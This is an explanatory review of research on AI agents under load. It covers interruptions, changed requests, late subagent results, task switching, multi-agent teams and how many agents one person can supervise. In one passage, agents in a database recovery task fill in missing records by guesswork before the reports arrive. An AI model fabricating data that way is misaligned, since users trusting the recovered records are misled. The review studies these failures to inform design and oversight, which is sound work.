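*CORPGEN* (Jaye, Kumankumah and colleagues, 2026) makes the much stronger claim that agents degrade "catastrophically" when they have dozens of office tasks in one session. One of its agents completed 16.7% of the tasks (2 of 12) in a session of about 12 and 8.7% (4 of 46) in a session of 46, a difference that could easily be chance. The larger session also included tasks that were not in the smaller one, and both sessions had the same six-hour cap. Without scores for the same tasks done one at a time, we can't tell whether the agent would have completed any more of the 46 that way.

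## Interruptions, changed requests and late results

While an agent is working on a task, the user may change the request, another task may take priority for a while, or a late result may undermine work the agent has already finished. Each of these events calls for a different response.

| Event | Update | Keep | Avoid | Recheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user changes the request | The goal and everything derived from the old one | Progress that still serves the new request | Acting on the old request | Forms, files and figures from before the change |
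| Another task interrupts the first | The agent's picture of anything that changed meanwhile | The first task's requirements, decisions and progress | Mixing up the tasks, or never returning | Whether new work still meets the first task's earlier requirements |
| A result arrives late | Only the work that the result affects | All other finished work | Repeating an action, or replacing new information with old | The changed parts, with tests run after the change |

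### When the user changes the request

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao et al., 2026) introduced InterruptBench, which is based on 165 tasks on websites such as a shop, a forum and a map. Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote each task in three ways, so that the first request was incomplete, wrong or too restrictive. A later message added the missing detail (an addition), corrected the mistake (a revision) or withdrew the unwanted condition (a retraction). The researchers ran the agent on the flawed request, replayed the first 60% of its actions and then inserted the later message.

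In one task, the user wants to compare walking and driving times to a university, then gives a different starting point. A successful agent changed the starting point on the map and calculated both routes again. An unsuccessful one left the old starting point in the form and reported times for the wrong trip.

The table shows how often each model satisfied the final request, and how many more tokens it wrote on average than in a run without the message.

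| Model | Success: addition | Revision | Retraction | Extra tokens: addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 54% | 52% | +138 | −785 | −1,061 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 41% | 39% | +671 | −202 | −137 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 37% | 38% | +1,699 | −204 | +9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% | 26% | 30% | +186 | −49 | −330 |
| Qwen3-235B | 27% | 26% | 28% | +38 | −99 | −156 |
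| Mistral Large 3 | 22% | 18% | 19% | +89 | +1,146 | −287 |

The type of change made little difference to success but affected the number of actions more. Additions changed the average by less than one action, while retractions saved between 1.7 and 8.1 actions, probably because an agent keeps searching when its request is impossible or very narrow.

These figures show how much the messages helped, not how much harm the interruptions did. The runs without the message were still scored against the final request, so Opus succeeded in only 13% of them for additions and 2% for revisions, compared with 54% when it received the revision. Measuring the harm of receiving a message late would require giving the same models the correct request from the start, which Zou and colleagues did not do. Every message was also supposed to change the right answer, but Opus solved 30% of the retraction tasks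 without receiving the retraction, so evidently many of the withdrawn conditions made no difference to the answer.

The researchers also varied when the message arrived. Opus succeeded 47% of the time when the message came a fifth of the way through the task and 57% when it came four fifths of the way through, while DeepSeek's success rate fell from 30% to 24%. Zou and colleagues conclude that large models can repair work in progress and smaller ones get stuck in it. They may be right, but the published results for Haiku and DeepSeek are identical on every website at three of the four points tested, so one set is probably a copying error.

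In a harder version, the user made three changes of mixed types. After all three, Opus reached 42% and DeepSeek 21%, both lower than with a single change. Haiku reached 39%, about the same as before. The harder version also started from worse requests, so the number of interruptions may not explain the lower scores.

### Leaving a task and coming back

Unlike InterruptBench, *Switch-SWE* (Chang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) makes a controlled comparison between interrupted and uninterrupted work. It uses 200 programming tasks from 19 Python projects. Each task consists of several requests, such as a new feature followed by changes that reviewers wanted. In the uninterrupted session, the agent receives these requests one after another. In the switched session, it receives the same requests in the same words, but between them it works on four other unfinished tasks from the same project.

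A typical switched session has 22 requests and returns to the main task three times. Each task has its own copy of the project, so work on one task can't overwrite work on another. Every request specifies which copy to use. Only the main task counts towards the score.

| Agent's model | Uninterrupted | Switched | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.5% | 41.5% | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.5% | 38.0% | 14.5 |
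| GLM-5.3 | 49.0% | 43.0% | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 48.0% | 34.5% | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 46.5% | 31.5% | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 41.0% | 28.0% | 13.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 29.5% | 23.0% | 6.5 |

All seven agents did worse, by an average of 11.5 points. Each agent attempted each task only once per condition, so the smallest losses may be partly chance. The drop is a load effect, but its size is less certain because Chang and colleagues chose the tasks partly based on earlier runs, which may have favoured tasks that are sensitive to switching.

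Two examples show what goes wrong. In one, DeepSeek had to treat yes/no options differently from other options, first for fixed default values and later for computed ones. After returning from other work, it handled the computed values correctly but left the fixed ones wrong. In the other, GPT-5.6 Sol returned to the right copy and made the right repair, but then looked through the changes in all five copies when preparing its submission, and submitted nothing the grader could use.

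The switched sessions also had much longer contexts, so switching may not be the whole cause. The average model call processed about 83,000 tokens instead of 48,000 for Claude Opus 5, and about 253,000 instead of 77,000 for DeepSeek. A useful control would have the agent finish the other four tasks first and then do the main one without a break. Semenov and Dorofeev's agent lost nothing when it did 89 tasks one after another in a single session, but their harness deleted old work. Time limits may also have contributed, because a session could continue after a timeout at most three times, however many requests it contained.

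Because only the main task was scored, an agent could also protect it by neglecting the others. GLM-5.3, which lost the least, made only 1.7 times as many model calls in switched sessions as in uninterrupted ones, compared to 2.7 to 4.3 times for the other agents. (The paper's text gives a higher minimum than its table, so the GLM-5.3 figure may be wrong.)

Better context management brought DeepSeek and GLM-5.3 within a point of their uninterrupted scores. Chang and colleagues wrote a plug-in that shows the model only the history relevant to the current task. This raised DeepSeek's score with task switching from 31.5% to 42.5%, and adding notes on each task's requirements, progress and remaining work raised it to 47.0%. GLM-5.3 went from 43.0% to 46.5% and then 48.5%. The plug-in also shortens the context, so these results don't show whether mixed-up tasks or context length caused the lower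 scores.

The average loss was 8.1 points when the other tasks involved files in the same directories as the main task, and 14.9 points when they involved files elsewhere, so similarity between the tasks doesn't seem to be the main problem. Chang and colleagues suggest that working on nearby files may teach the agent something useful, though the two groups had different main tasks.

*Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied interruptions in simulated buildings, where an agent has to reach a series of places or objects. When a more urgent task arrives, the agent finishes its current goal, does the urgent task and then continues with the next goal on its original list. Some runs have one interruption, some have two in a row, and some have one inside another.

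MTU3D, the best of the existing navigation models tested, reached 41% of first goals after returning to an interrupted task, compared with 37% of all goals and 31% of first goals in an inserted task. These results show no sign that resuming a task hurt performance, but the study had no uninterrupted runs for comparison. The simulator also repeated the next instruction on return, so the agent only had to find the next target from a new position and didn't have to remember what it had left unfinished.

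Further training raised the 41% to 45%. Nearly all of that gain came from training the model to pick the right target in general, and giving extra weight to decisions after a return added little. A second interruption didn't consistently lower the newly trained model's success rate. The rate was lower after the second return than after the first in two datasets (18% against 33%, and 39% against 54%) but higher in the third (66% against 44%).

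### When a result arrives late

An agent that delegates work can continue while its subagents are busy, but their results may arrive after it has made decisions without them. *Async-RBench* has 200 tasks, 25 for each of eight kinds of late result. Software holds back the subagents' results and releases the important one when it is likely to cause trouble. The agent has to work out for itself whether the result is current and what it affects. The last column gives the average event score of nine agents on a scale of 0 to 100.

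| What arrives | Example | Right response | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritative information | Invoice details arrive after the agent has checked its summary table | Correct the table | 29.1 |
| An outdated report | An old offer arrives after the agent has saved a new $42 agreement | Keep the new agreement | 40.2 |
| A conflicting report | New evidence on a slow database arrives after the agent has ranked the causes | Judge by the evidence, not the order of arrival | 31.2 |
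| A duplicate | The same completion message arrives twice | Don't repeat the work | 8.6 |
| A complete result after a partial one | A merged spreadsheet follows separate columns | Use the full version and check that rows match | 21.3 |
| A subagent's failure | A delivery subagent declines an order | Reassign that order and keep the other routes | 12.2 |
| A change of scope | A soundtrack arrives after the agent has planned to add it to one slide | Make it play across all slides | 57.5 |
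| A delayed key result | A diagnosis is late while fewer subagents can run | Decide whether to wait, and keep finished work | 60.7 |

The event score gives equal weight to how the agent responded and how things turned out:

$$\text{event score} = 100 \times \frac{P + Q}{2}.$$

$P$ is the average of up to four marks, each between 0 and 1, for making the necessary changes, keeping valid work, avoiding forbidden actions and rechecking the result. The average excludes any that don't apply. $Q$ is the share of the required outcome that the agent achieved.

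In one case, GPT-5.6 Terra was writing a research proposal when a late result added requirements on speed and memory use. Terra got a mark of 1 for including them, 1 for keeping the original research goals, and 0 for never reviewing the revised proposal. No action was forbidden, so $P$ is the average of these three marks, or 2/3. The final proposal met every requirement, so $Q$ is 1 and the event score is 83.3.

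Overall scores ranged from 19.2 for Gemini 3 Flash to 45.1 for Claude Sonnet 5. Recovery programs written for each event scored above 96, so a perfect response was possible in almost every case. But an agent also scores zero if it ends the run before the late result arrives, even if its work is correct. This rule is especially harsh for duplicates, which contain nothing the agent needs. The paper doesn't report how many of the zeros come from runs that ended early, so the very low scores for duplicates and failed subagents don't prove that agents handle these events worst.

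All nine agents also completed fewer whole tasks when results arrived one by one than when they arrived together. Their completion rates fell by 1.0 to 6.0 points, and the average fell from 29.7% to 26.0%. The agents coordinating the work also used more tokens. Terra's token use doubled, while its subagents' use hardly changed.

The delivery rules probably explain part of this gap. In the batched condition, the agent received nothing until every subagent had finished. In the other condition, it received at most one result per model call and usually had up to four responses to deal with it before the next one came. In practice, subagents report whenever they finish, often at a harmless moment, so the gap could be smaller. It could also be larger, because several important results may arrive at once, which the benchmark prevents.

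With one-by-one delivery, an agent could also finish while a subagent was still working. In a scheduling task, Qwen3.5 27B gave its final answer before one of two required sets of plans had arrived, and the shutdown cancelled the subagent that was preparing it. With batched delivery, the same model received both sets and succeeded. A harness could prevent this failure by not letting the agent finish until all required work has come back. It would be harder to prevent what Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K2.5 did in a database recovery task. They opened the database before any report had arrived and filled in missing records by guesswork, though both had recovered the data properly in the batched runs. (The subagents ran separately in the two conditions, so some of the differences may be chance.)

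AsyncTool's simpler delays also lowered success rates. Neither benchmark shows that agents should always wait, since working in the meantime may save time, which success rates don't measure.

Telling three agents to make a new plan after every result raised their event scores by only 2.6 to 3.5 points and required 7.5% to 10.2% more model calls. *Async-RBench* doesn't report whether the agents made new plans. Even if they did, an agent can make a new plan without realizing that a report is outdated, and it doesn't need a new plan when the report is a duplicate.

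### How people resume a task

Psychologists measure how disruptive an interruption is by the resumption lag, the time between a person's last response in the interrupting task and their first response in the resumed one. Altmann and Trafton's *Task Interruption* reports a lag of 3.8 seconds, twice the 1.9 seconds between uninterrupted actions. People can also forget to return to a task, or repeat or skip a step when they return.

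Altmann and Trafton (2002) explain these effects with their memory-for-goals theory. Each goal has a level of activation, and the most active goal controls what the person does. Activation rises when the person uses or rehearses the goal, and decays over time. If a phone call interrupts someone writing an email, the goal of finishing the email decays during the call while goals related to the call compete with it, so the person needs time to reactivate it afterwards. A cue such as a half-written sentence can help if the person has connected it with the goal.

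Several experiments fit this account. *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis) found that people took longer to resume a task after longer and more demanding interruptions. *Contextual Cues Aid Recovery From Interruption* (Hodgetts and Jones) found that people resumed a puzzle faster if they had a moment to take in visual cues before switching, but more slowly if those cues had changed when they came back.

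Hirsch, Moretti and colleagues (2023) tested another possibility, that people actively suppress the old task when they switch, in *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts*. They found that the last step before an interruption seemed to stay active instead. But not every result fully supports the memory-for-goals theory, which predicts that people with greater working memory capacity will resume both faster and more accurately. In *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions*, they resumed more accurately but no faster.

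### What carries over to agents

An agent's earlier goal can't decay while it is still in the context, because the text is the same after a week as after a minute. The agent therefore doesn't need to rehearse it. The effect of an interruption depends on how much text it adds and whether that text contains competing goals, not on its duration in itself. In this respect, the mixed-up submissions in Switch-SWE resemble interference in human memory, although the mechanism is different.

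Cues also help agents, for instance when a request names the right copy of a project. People resume more slowly when their cues have changed, and an agent may similarly make mistakes if a file has changed since the agent last read it. Unlike a person, the agent can simply read the file again.

The closest equivalent to a resumption lag is the extra computation an agent uses after returning to the main task. In Switch-SWE, the resumed parts of the main task used 1.4 to 3.0 times as many tokens as the entire uninterrupted session. Most agents made about the same number of model calls, so the increase came mainly from processing a longer context on each call.

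After compaction, an agent can really forget a suspended goal, because the summary may leave it out. The loss is sudden and depends on what the summary includes, not on how much time has passed. This makes cues saved before the switch much more important. The Switch-SWE agents used their harnesses' normal compaction, so some of their losses may have come from summaries. Chang and colleagues don't report how often compaction occurred.

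KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, tested the value of such cues by giving one agent's unfinished work to another. The second agent lacks the first one's context, so it is in a similar position to an agent that has lost its own. The researchers stopped agents at 181 points in 75 software tasks, then had three models continue from the same files, with or without information about the earlier work.

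| Model that continued | Solved: files only | With summary notes | With full record | Median events: files only | With summary notes | With full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.4% | 51.4% | 52.5% | 99 | 53 | 41 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 42.5% | 44.2% | 49.2% | 49 | 33 | 21 |
| Devstral Small 2 | 34.3% | 43.6% | 49.2% | 175 | 123 | 73 |

An event is an action by the model or a result from a tool. Notes saved a lot of work but had less effect on success, and the improvements in success for Qwen and Gemma could be due to chance. Notes with fixed headings did about as well as free-form summaries. The full record saved the most work but made the first prompt about nine times as long as the notes did.

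Files alone worked least well when the first agent had just changed its code in response to a failed test. The models then needed a median of 122 to 191 events, because the files showed the new code but not which test had failed or why the agent had made the change. A person has to take in such cues before switching tasks, but a harness that has kept the full record can still write the notes after an unexpected interruption.

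## Dividing the work among several agents

Much of the harm from load comes from what builds up in an agent's context, such as old errors, irrelevant text and instructions for other tasks. A user could avoid this buildup by giving each part of a job to a fresh agent that sees only what it needs. If dividing work this way had no drawbacks, there would be little reason to worry about load.

But a fresh agent has to learn what the others have done, usually from a summary, which can leave things out just as a compaction summary can. Two agents may do the same work twice or make incompatible choices, and someone has to merge the results. Agents that run on the same model may also make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. A manager agent that hands out the work has its own load and may fail to take on waiting tasks.

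### When a handoff is worth its cost

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, describe this trade-off with a stylised model. A task is a chain of $L$ steps that all have to succeed. The task description takes up $c_0$ tokens and every step adds $k$ more, so a single agent has $c_0 + kt$ tokens in its context at step $t$. The chance $\varepsilon(c)$ of failing a step rises with the length $c$ of the context. To replace products of probabilities with sums, the model uses the loss

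$$g(c) = -\ln(1 - \varepsilon(c)),$$

which is close to the failure rate when that rate is small. If the losses over a whole task add up to $G$, the task succeeds with probability $e^{-G}$.

Alternatively, a new agent can take over after every $m$ steps. It starts with the task description and a summary of $s$ tokens, so its context is short again, but each handoff adds a loss $h$ because the summary is incomplete. Splitting wins if the shorter contexts save more than the handoffs cost:

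$$\sum_{t=1}^{L} \left[\, g(c_t^{\text{single}}) - g(c_t^{\text{split}}) \,\right] > h \times (\text{number of handoffs}),$$

where $c_t$ is the context length at step $t$ in each system. If context length has no effect on accuracy, the left side is zero and splitting never wins. If the loss keeps rising with length, splitting wins on any task that is long enough.

Anchan and Sen's example is a ledger that an agent reconciles one transaction at a time. The task description has 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400 and a summary has 300. The loss per step is 0.002 plus 0.000005 for every token in the context. A fresh agent therefore fails about 1% of steps, while a single agent fails 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the 100th. Each handoff has a loss of 0.02, or about a 2% chance of ruining the result. With these numbers, the model gives the following chances of getting the whole ledger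 right:

| Transactions | One agent | New agent after every transaction | New agent after every five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 56% | 71% |
| 50 | 6% | 22% | 41% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 5% | 16% |

Handing over after every transaction beats using a single agent only when the task has at least 22 transactions. On a long task, the best number of steps per agent is about $\sqrt{2h/(\lambda k)}$, where $\lambda$ is the added loss per token. In this example the formula gives 4.5, so handing over every four or five transactions works best.

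The model assumes that steps fail independently and that agents never repair mistakes. Handing the task to a second agent also has the same effect in the model as compaction, in which the first agent replaces its own context with a summary. The condition therefore identifies when to clear a context, by either method, but not when a team is better than a single agent.

Anchan and Sen tested the model on ledgers with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight language model. Its rate of wrong transactions rose from 2.7% with less than 2,000 tokens in the context to 71% with more than 36,000. To estimate the handoff penalty, they had it continue some ledgers both from the full history and from a note. They then ran 100 ledgers of each length, once with a single agent and once with a new agent after every five transactions.

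| Transactions | Right final balance: one agent | Right final balance: split |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

Splitting the work did better at every length tested, and on a closely related measure the predicted success rates were within 9 percentage points of the observed rates. The predictive model placed the crossover, the length above which splitting does better, at about 10 transactions, but the shortest ledgers had 20, so the experiment didn't test it. The estimated loss from handoffs was also very uncertain, with a 95% interval that included zero. The steep rise in failures was measured on a small language model that could write only 512 tokens per step. For a model that loses little accuracy as its context grows, splitting would start to help only on much longer ledgers, if at all.

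### Parallel and sequential tasks

A chain of agents saves no time, but a team can also work in parallel. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google Research, Google DeepMind and MIT, compared single agents with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and the system joins their answers without comparing them. A centralised team has a manager agent that assigns the work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate their answers. A hybrid team has both a manager and direct discussion between agents.

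The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six benchmarks. Single agents and teams had the same total computing budget, so each member of a team had less to work with. These are average success rates:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
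| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Software repair | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Terminal tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

In the financial tasks, one agent could read the news about a company while another read its official filings and a third looked at its operations, and none of them needed the others' results. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depended on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although only the crafting agent had anything useful to do. Decentralised and hybrid teams also had large gains on finance and large losses in Minecraft.

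Kim and colleagues also propose a rule that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The rule fits the two extreme cases, but those also differ in how well the work divides, and six benchmarks are too few to separate the two explanations. Terminal tasks fit the rule badly, since single agents scored only 34% and adding a manager still lowered performance. The rule predicted the right direction in 15 of 16 later checks, but each check used only 20 tasks. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

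### How errors pass through a team

According to the study, independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, from the tokens in each run, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. They don't count wrong answers, which couldn't increase 17-fold because single agents already fail about half the tasks. By the study's other measure, which compares the share of failed tasks, teams made 1.1 to 1.3 times as many errors as single agents.

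The difference between the designs is still plausible, because nobody in an independent team compares the answers, so one agent's mistake goes straight into the result. In a centralised team, a manager can notice that two reports contradict each other or that one ignores an earlier fact. Such omissions occurred at a rate of 24.1% in independent teams and 8.3% in centralised ones. But more communication was not always better. Misunderstandings and conflicts over who does what occurred at a rate of 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams.

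### Newer models and larger teams

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the 45% rule on customer service, with some newer models such as Gemini 3 Flash. The team of agents had a manager that talked to the customer, an agent that used the company's database and an adviser on company policy. On average, the team scored 28 points lower than a single agent. In the two cases where the rule clearly predicted a gain, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower.

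The team was poorly designed, however. Its manager never saw the exact definitions of the tools, and when it ordered a change to the data, the database agent carried out the order exactly as written only a quarter of the time. The team also had a token limit, which cut off up to 68% of its conversations, depending on the model and the kind of service. Without the limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens. The experiment shows how much a bad handoff can hurt a team's performance, but a team whose manager knows the tools might do much better.

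Yang and Shi also found a statistical problem with the rule. A lucky single-agent score makes the team look worse by comparison, and an unlucky one makes it look better. Gains from teamwork will therefore seem to shrink as single-agent scores rise, even if the actual gains don't.

Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* quotes Diyi Yang, senior author of a study of paired coding agents, as saying that the best agents "lose nearly half their capability" when they share work.

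The best evidence for large teams comes from Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agensh*. Their system has no manager. Each agent chooses a subtask, announces it to the others, tests its work and merges it into a shared code repository. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had six hours to rebuild each of the five hardest programs in ProgramBench without seeing the original code. The share of tests that the new programs passed rose with the number of agents:

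| Agents | Average of five programs | Pandoc, a document converter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | 33.9% |
| 8 | 20.7% | not stated |
| 32 | 26.5% | not stated |
| 128 | 28.8% | 50.9% |
| 1,024 | not tested | 55.1% |

Here the teams had as much time as the single agent but far more computing power. Zhan and colleagues did not compare them with one agent that worked for longer, or with the best of 128 separate attempts. Their results show that a large team can use more computing power to get further before a deadline, but inefficiently. On pandoc, the last 896 agents added only four points.

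Dividing work among agents adds communication. In the teams that *Avalon-M1* (2026) studied, code output grew more slowly than the number of agents, while public messages grew faster. A larger team may also solve fewer tasks than a smaller one. In *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), GPT-5-mini on its own solved 38 of 89 tasks at least once in three runs. A mid-sized team solved 47, but the largest solved only 39. Parallel work also saves less time than one might expect, because the team has to wait for its slowest agent. Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides (2026), in *Latency and Cost of Multi-Agent Intelligent Tutoring at Scale*, measured a tutoring system with three parallel agents. With ten simultaneous users on the standard service, each agent typically took about 3 seconds, but it took about 4 seconds for all three to finish.

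### Several agents on the same question

Instead of dividing a task, a user can give all of it to several agents and take the majority answer. Suppose that three agents each err 10% of the time, and that wrong answers agree. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when two or three of them err:

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028.$$

If three agents each answer 10% of questions wrong and their errors are independent, majority voting cuts the error rate to 2.8%. If they always err on the same questions, the rate stays at 10%. If they all give the same answer, right or wrong, on half of the questions and err independently on the other half, the majority is wrong 6.4% of the time, and adding more agents cannot bring the rate below 5%.

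Voting can make errors more likely. If three independent agents are each wrong 60% of the time on a hard question, the majority is wrong 65% of the time.

Copies of one model are far from independent. In METR's data, repeated attempts at the same task usually either all succeed or all fail. Different models may have more varied weaknesses. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested a vote among three different models, which had to read web pages about nine chemicals, ten times each, and list the official hazard warnings.

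| System | Failed runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 87 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 |
| Majority vote | 1 of 90 |

The vote corrected 36 of the 37 individual failures, but GPT-5-mini alone did at least as well. The vote failed only once, when a technical fault removed Gemini's answer and one of the two remaining models left out a warning. The step that combines the answers can also fail, and Tunctürk and colleagues estimate that if it failed 5% of the time, the vote would lose most of its advantage over Gemini alone.

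The study can't show whether the models share weaknesses. All of Gemini's failures were on one chemical, and Qwen failed every time on three others. If the chemical Gemini failed on had been one of Qwen's three, the two would have outvoted GPT-5-mini about seven more times. Tunctürk and colleagues allow for shared failures in their calculations, but only up to the failure rate of the best model, which is close to zero. The calculations therefore leave out the most obvious danger, that the two weaker models fail together and outvote the best one.

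### Work that divides well

The evidence for splitting a task is strongest when agents can do the parts without one another's results, as in the financial research. It also helps if a person who knows the task decides how to divide it. Anchan and Sen describe a test by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which models had to work out several investors' transactions from long price tables. A division designed by experts, with separate agents for each investor, raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5. Teams designed by an automated system gained at most 6.6 points. The expert design raised GPT-4o's score only from 22.1 to 22.6, probably because the model couldn't do the individual parts reliably either.

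Sequential work can also be split if each agent can pass on everything the next one needs. Meyerson and colleagues had agents solve a million-step Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which involves moving disks between pegs, without an error. Several agents voted on each move, and the next agents received the exact position of every disk. Over a million handoffs, a one-in-a-million chance of losing information at each one would cut the chance of success to 37%. Few real tasks have a state that an agent can write down so completely.

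Splitting also works well when software can check each part before anyone builds on it. In *WybeCoder* (2026), agents write programs along with proofs that a computer can check. When GPT-5 divided a proof into smaller goals, continuing one attempt was better than starting a second for up to about 1,200 model calls. For agents that worked through the proof in sequence, continuing was better only up to about 22 calls.

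## How many agents one person can supervise

Software can check a proof, but in most work a person still has to judge what the agents produce. With enough agents, that person's attention limits how much gets done. Robotics researchers faced the same problem about twenty years ago and proposed a simple formula for it.

### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of robots or agents that one person can keep usefully at work. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two quantities. Neglect time ($NT$) is how long a robot works acceptably without attention. Interaction time ($IT$) is how long the person then needs to get it working acceptably again. One robot takes up a share $IT/(NT+IT)$ of the person's time, and fan-out is one divided by that share:

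$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT + IT}{IT} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1.$$

Suppose a coding agent works alone for 20 minutes, and the person then needs 5 minutes to read the result and give the next instruction. The agent takes up 5 of every 25 minutes of the person's time, so the person can supervise five agents, a fan-out of five. While one agent works, the person spends 5 minutes on each of the other four and returns to the first just as it finishes.

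This schedule leaves the person no spare time. Studies cited in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) found that operators do significantly worse when they are busy more than 70% of the time. Three agents would keep the person busy 60% of the time and four would take 80%, so three is probably more realistic than five.

A higher fan-out doesn't always mean more work gets done. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time. In the example, five agents finish 12 jobs an hour between them. If the same jobs took each agent 40 minutes, the fan-out would rise to nine, but they would still finish 12 an hour, because each job needs five minutes of the person's attention. Olsen and Goodrich also warn that interaction time grows with the number of robots, since the person has more to remember about each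 one.

### Time spent waiting

The formula assumes that every robot gets attention the moment it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell add a waiting time ($WT$), which has two sources. The operator may be busy with another drone, or may not have noticed the problem, which they call a loss of situation awareness. The formula becomes

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1.$$

If each agent in the example waits five minutes on average, the fan-out drops from five to three.

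Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits with 12 people, most with military or piloting experience, who each supervised four simulated drones. The drones waited an average of 264 seconds because of unnoticed problems and 35 seconds because of queues. Including the waits lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on which of four displays the operator used. The drop was still 36% with the most automated display, which armed and fired the drones' weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

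Only three people used each display, so the differences between displays may be due to chance. The software also counted a problem as unnoticed whenever the operator was taking no action, so it may have included problems that operators had noticed and were still thinking about.

### Where the formula fits coding agents

A drone that waits too long may miss its target or fly into danger, but a coding agent that has finished or asked a question stops and usually loses only time. If it waits because the person is busy with another agent, the person gets as much done as before. The version with waiting times is therefore too pessimistic for coding agents, except when the person is idle and hasn't noticed that an agent needs something. A notification can prevent most of those waits.

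Both versions are too optimistic in assuming that someone can tell when an agent has stopped doing useful work. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that looks effective because it is moving quickly towards its target, but is heading into a dead end. Similarly, a coding agent that has misunderstood a request can produce plausible code for hours, and each new piece of work may spread the error further.

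Systems with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human attention. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, so the first takes about a third more review time. They also cite a survey of 86 deployed agent systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, which suggests that neglect times are short in practice.

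### Why supervisors miss errors

People who watch for a rare signal miss it more often as time passes, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. They also become complacent and monitor a system less because it has worked well so far. According to a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, complacency affects experts as well as novices and arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. When someone supervises several agents, the agents constantly compete for that person's attention.

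Taking over from an agent also gets harder the less often it is necessary. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises Lisanne Bainbridge's "ironies of automation" from 1983: people who no longer do the routine work lose the experience they need when the automation fails. The cases that reach them are also likely to be unusual, since the automation handles the rest. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that an approver has to keep track of the agent's plan, current state and earlier actions. Someone returning from another agent has to reconstruct all of that.

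Dissanayake and colleagues tested how well people catch a coding agent's mistakes. Each of 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with the agent. Its code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the tests in two, and passed the tests but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functionality.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Each participant had only one agent to supervise.

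The success rate rose from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, so the study shows no vigilance decrement (a decline in attention over time). However, participants saw their results between the two halves, which may have made them more careful. A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. This evidence is weak because only six people did those 11 tasks, and success rates ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks.

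Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, but careful reading takes time too. If agents could work alone for 20 minutes, the basic formula would give a fan-out of 4.4 at 5.8 minutes per task and 2.9 at 10.8 minutes. Participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they caught a defect (62%, compared with 43% when they missed it), so the inactive drone operators may not all have failed to notice a problem.

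### People who run several coding agents

Most people run few agents at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that about two thirds of organisational and individual users of Codex never had overlapping requests in separate threads during the week it examined. Most of the others never had more than two at once.

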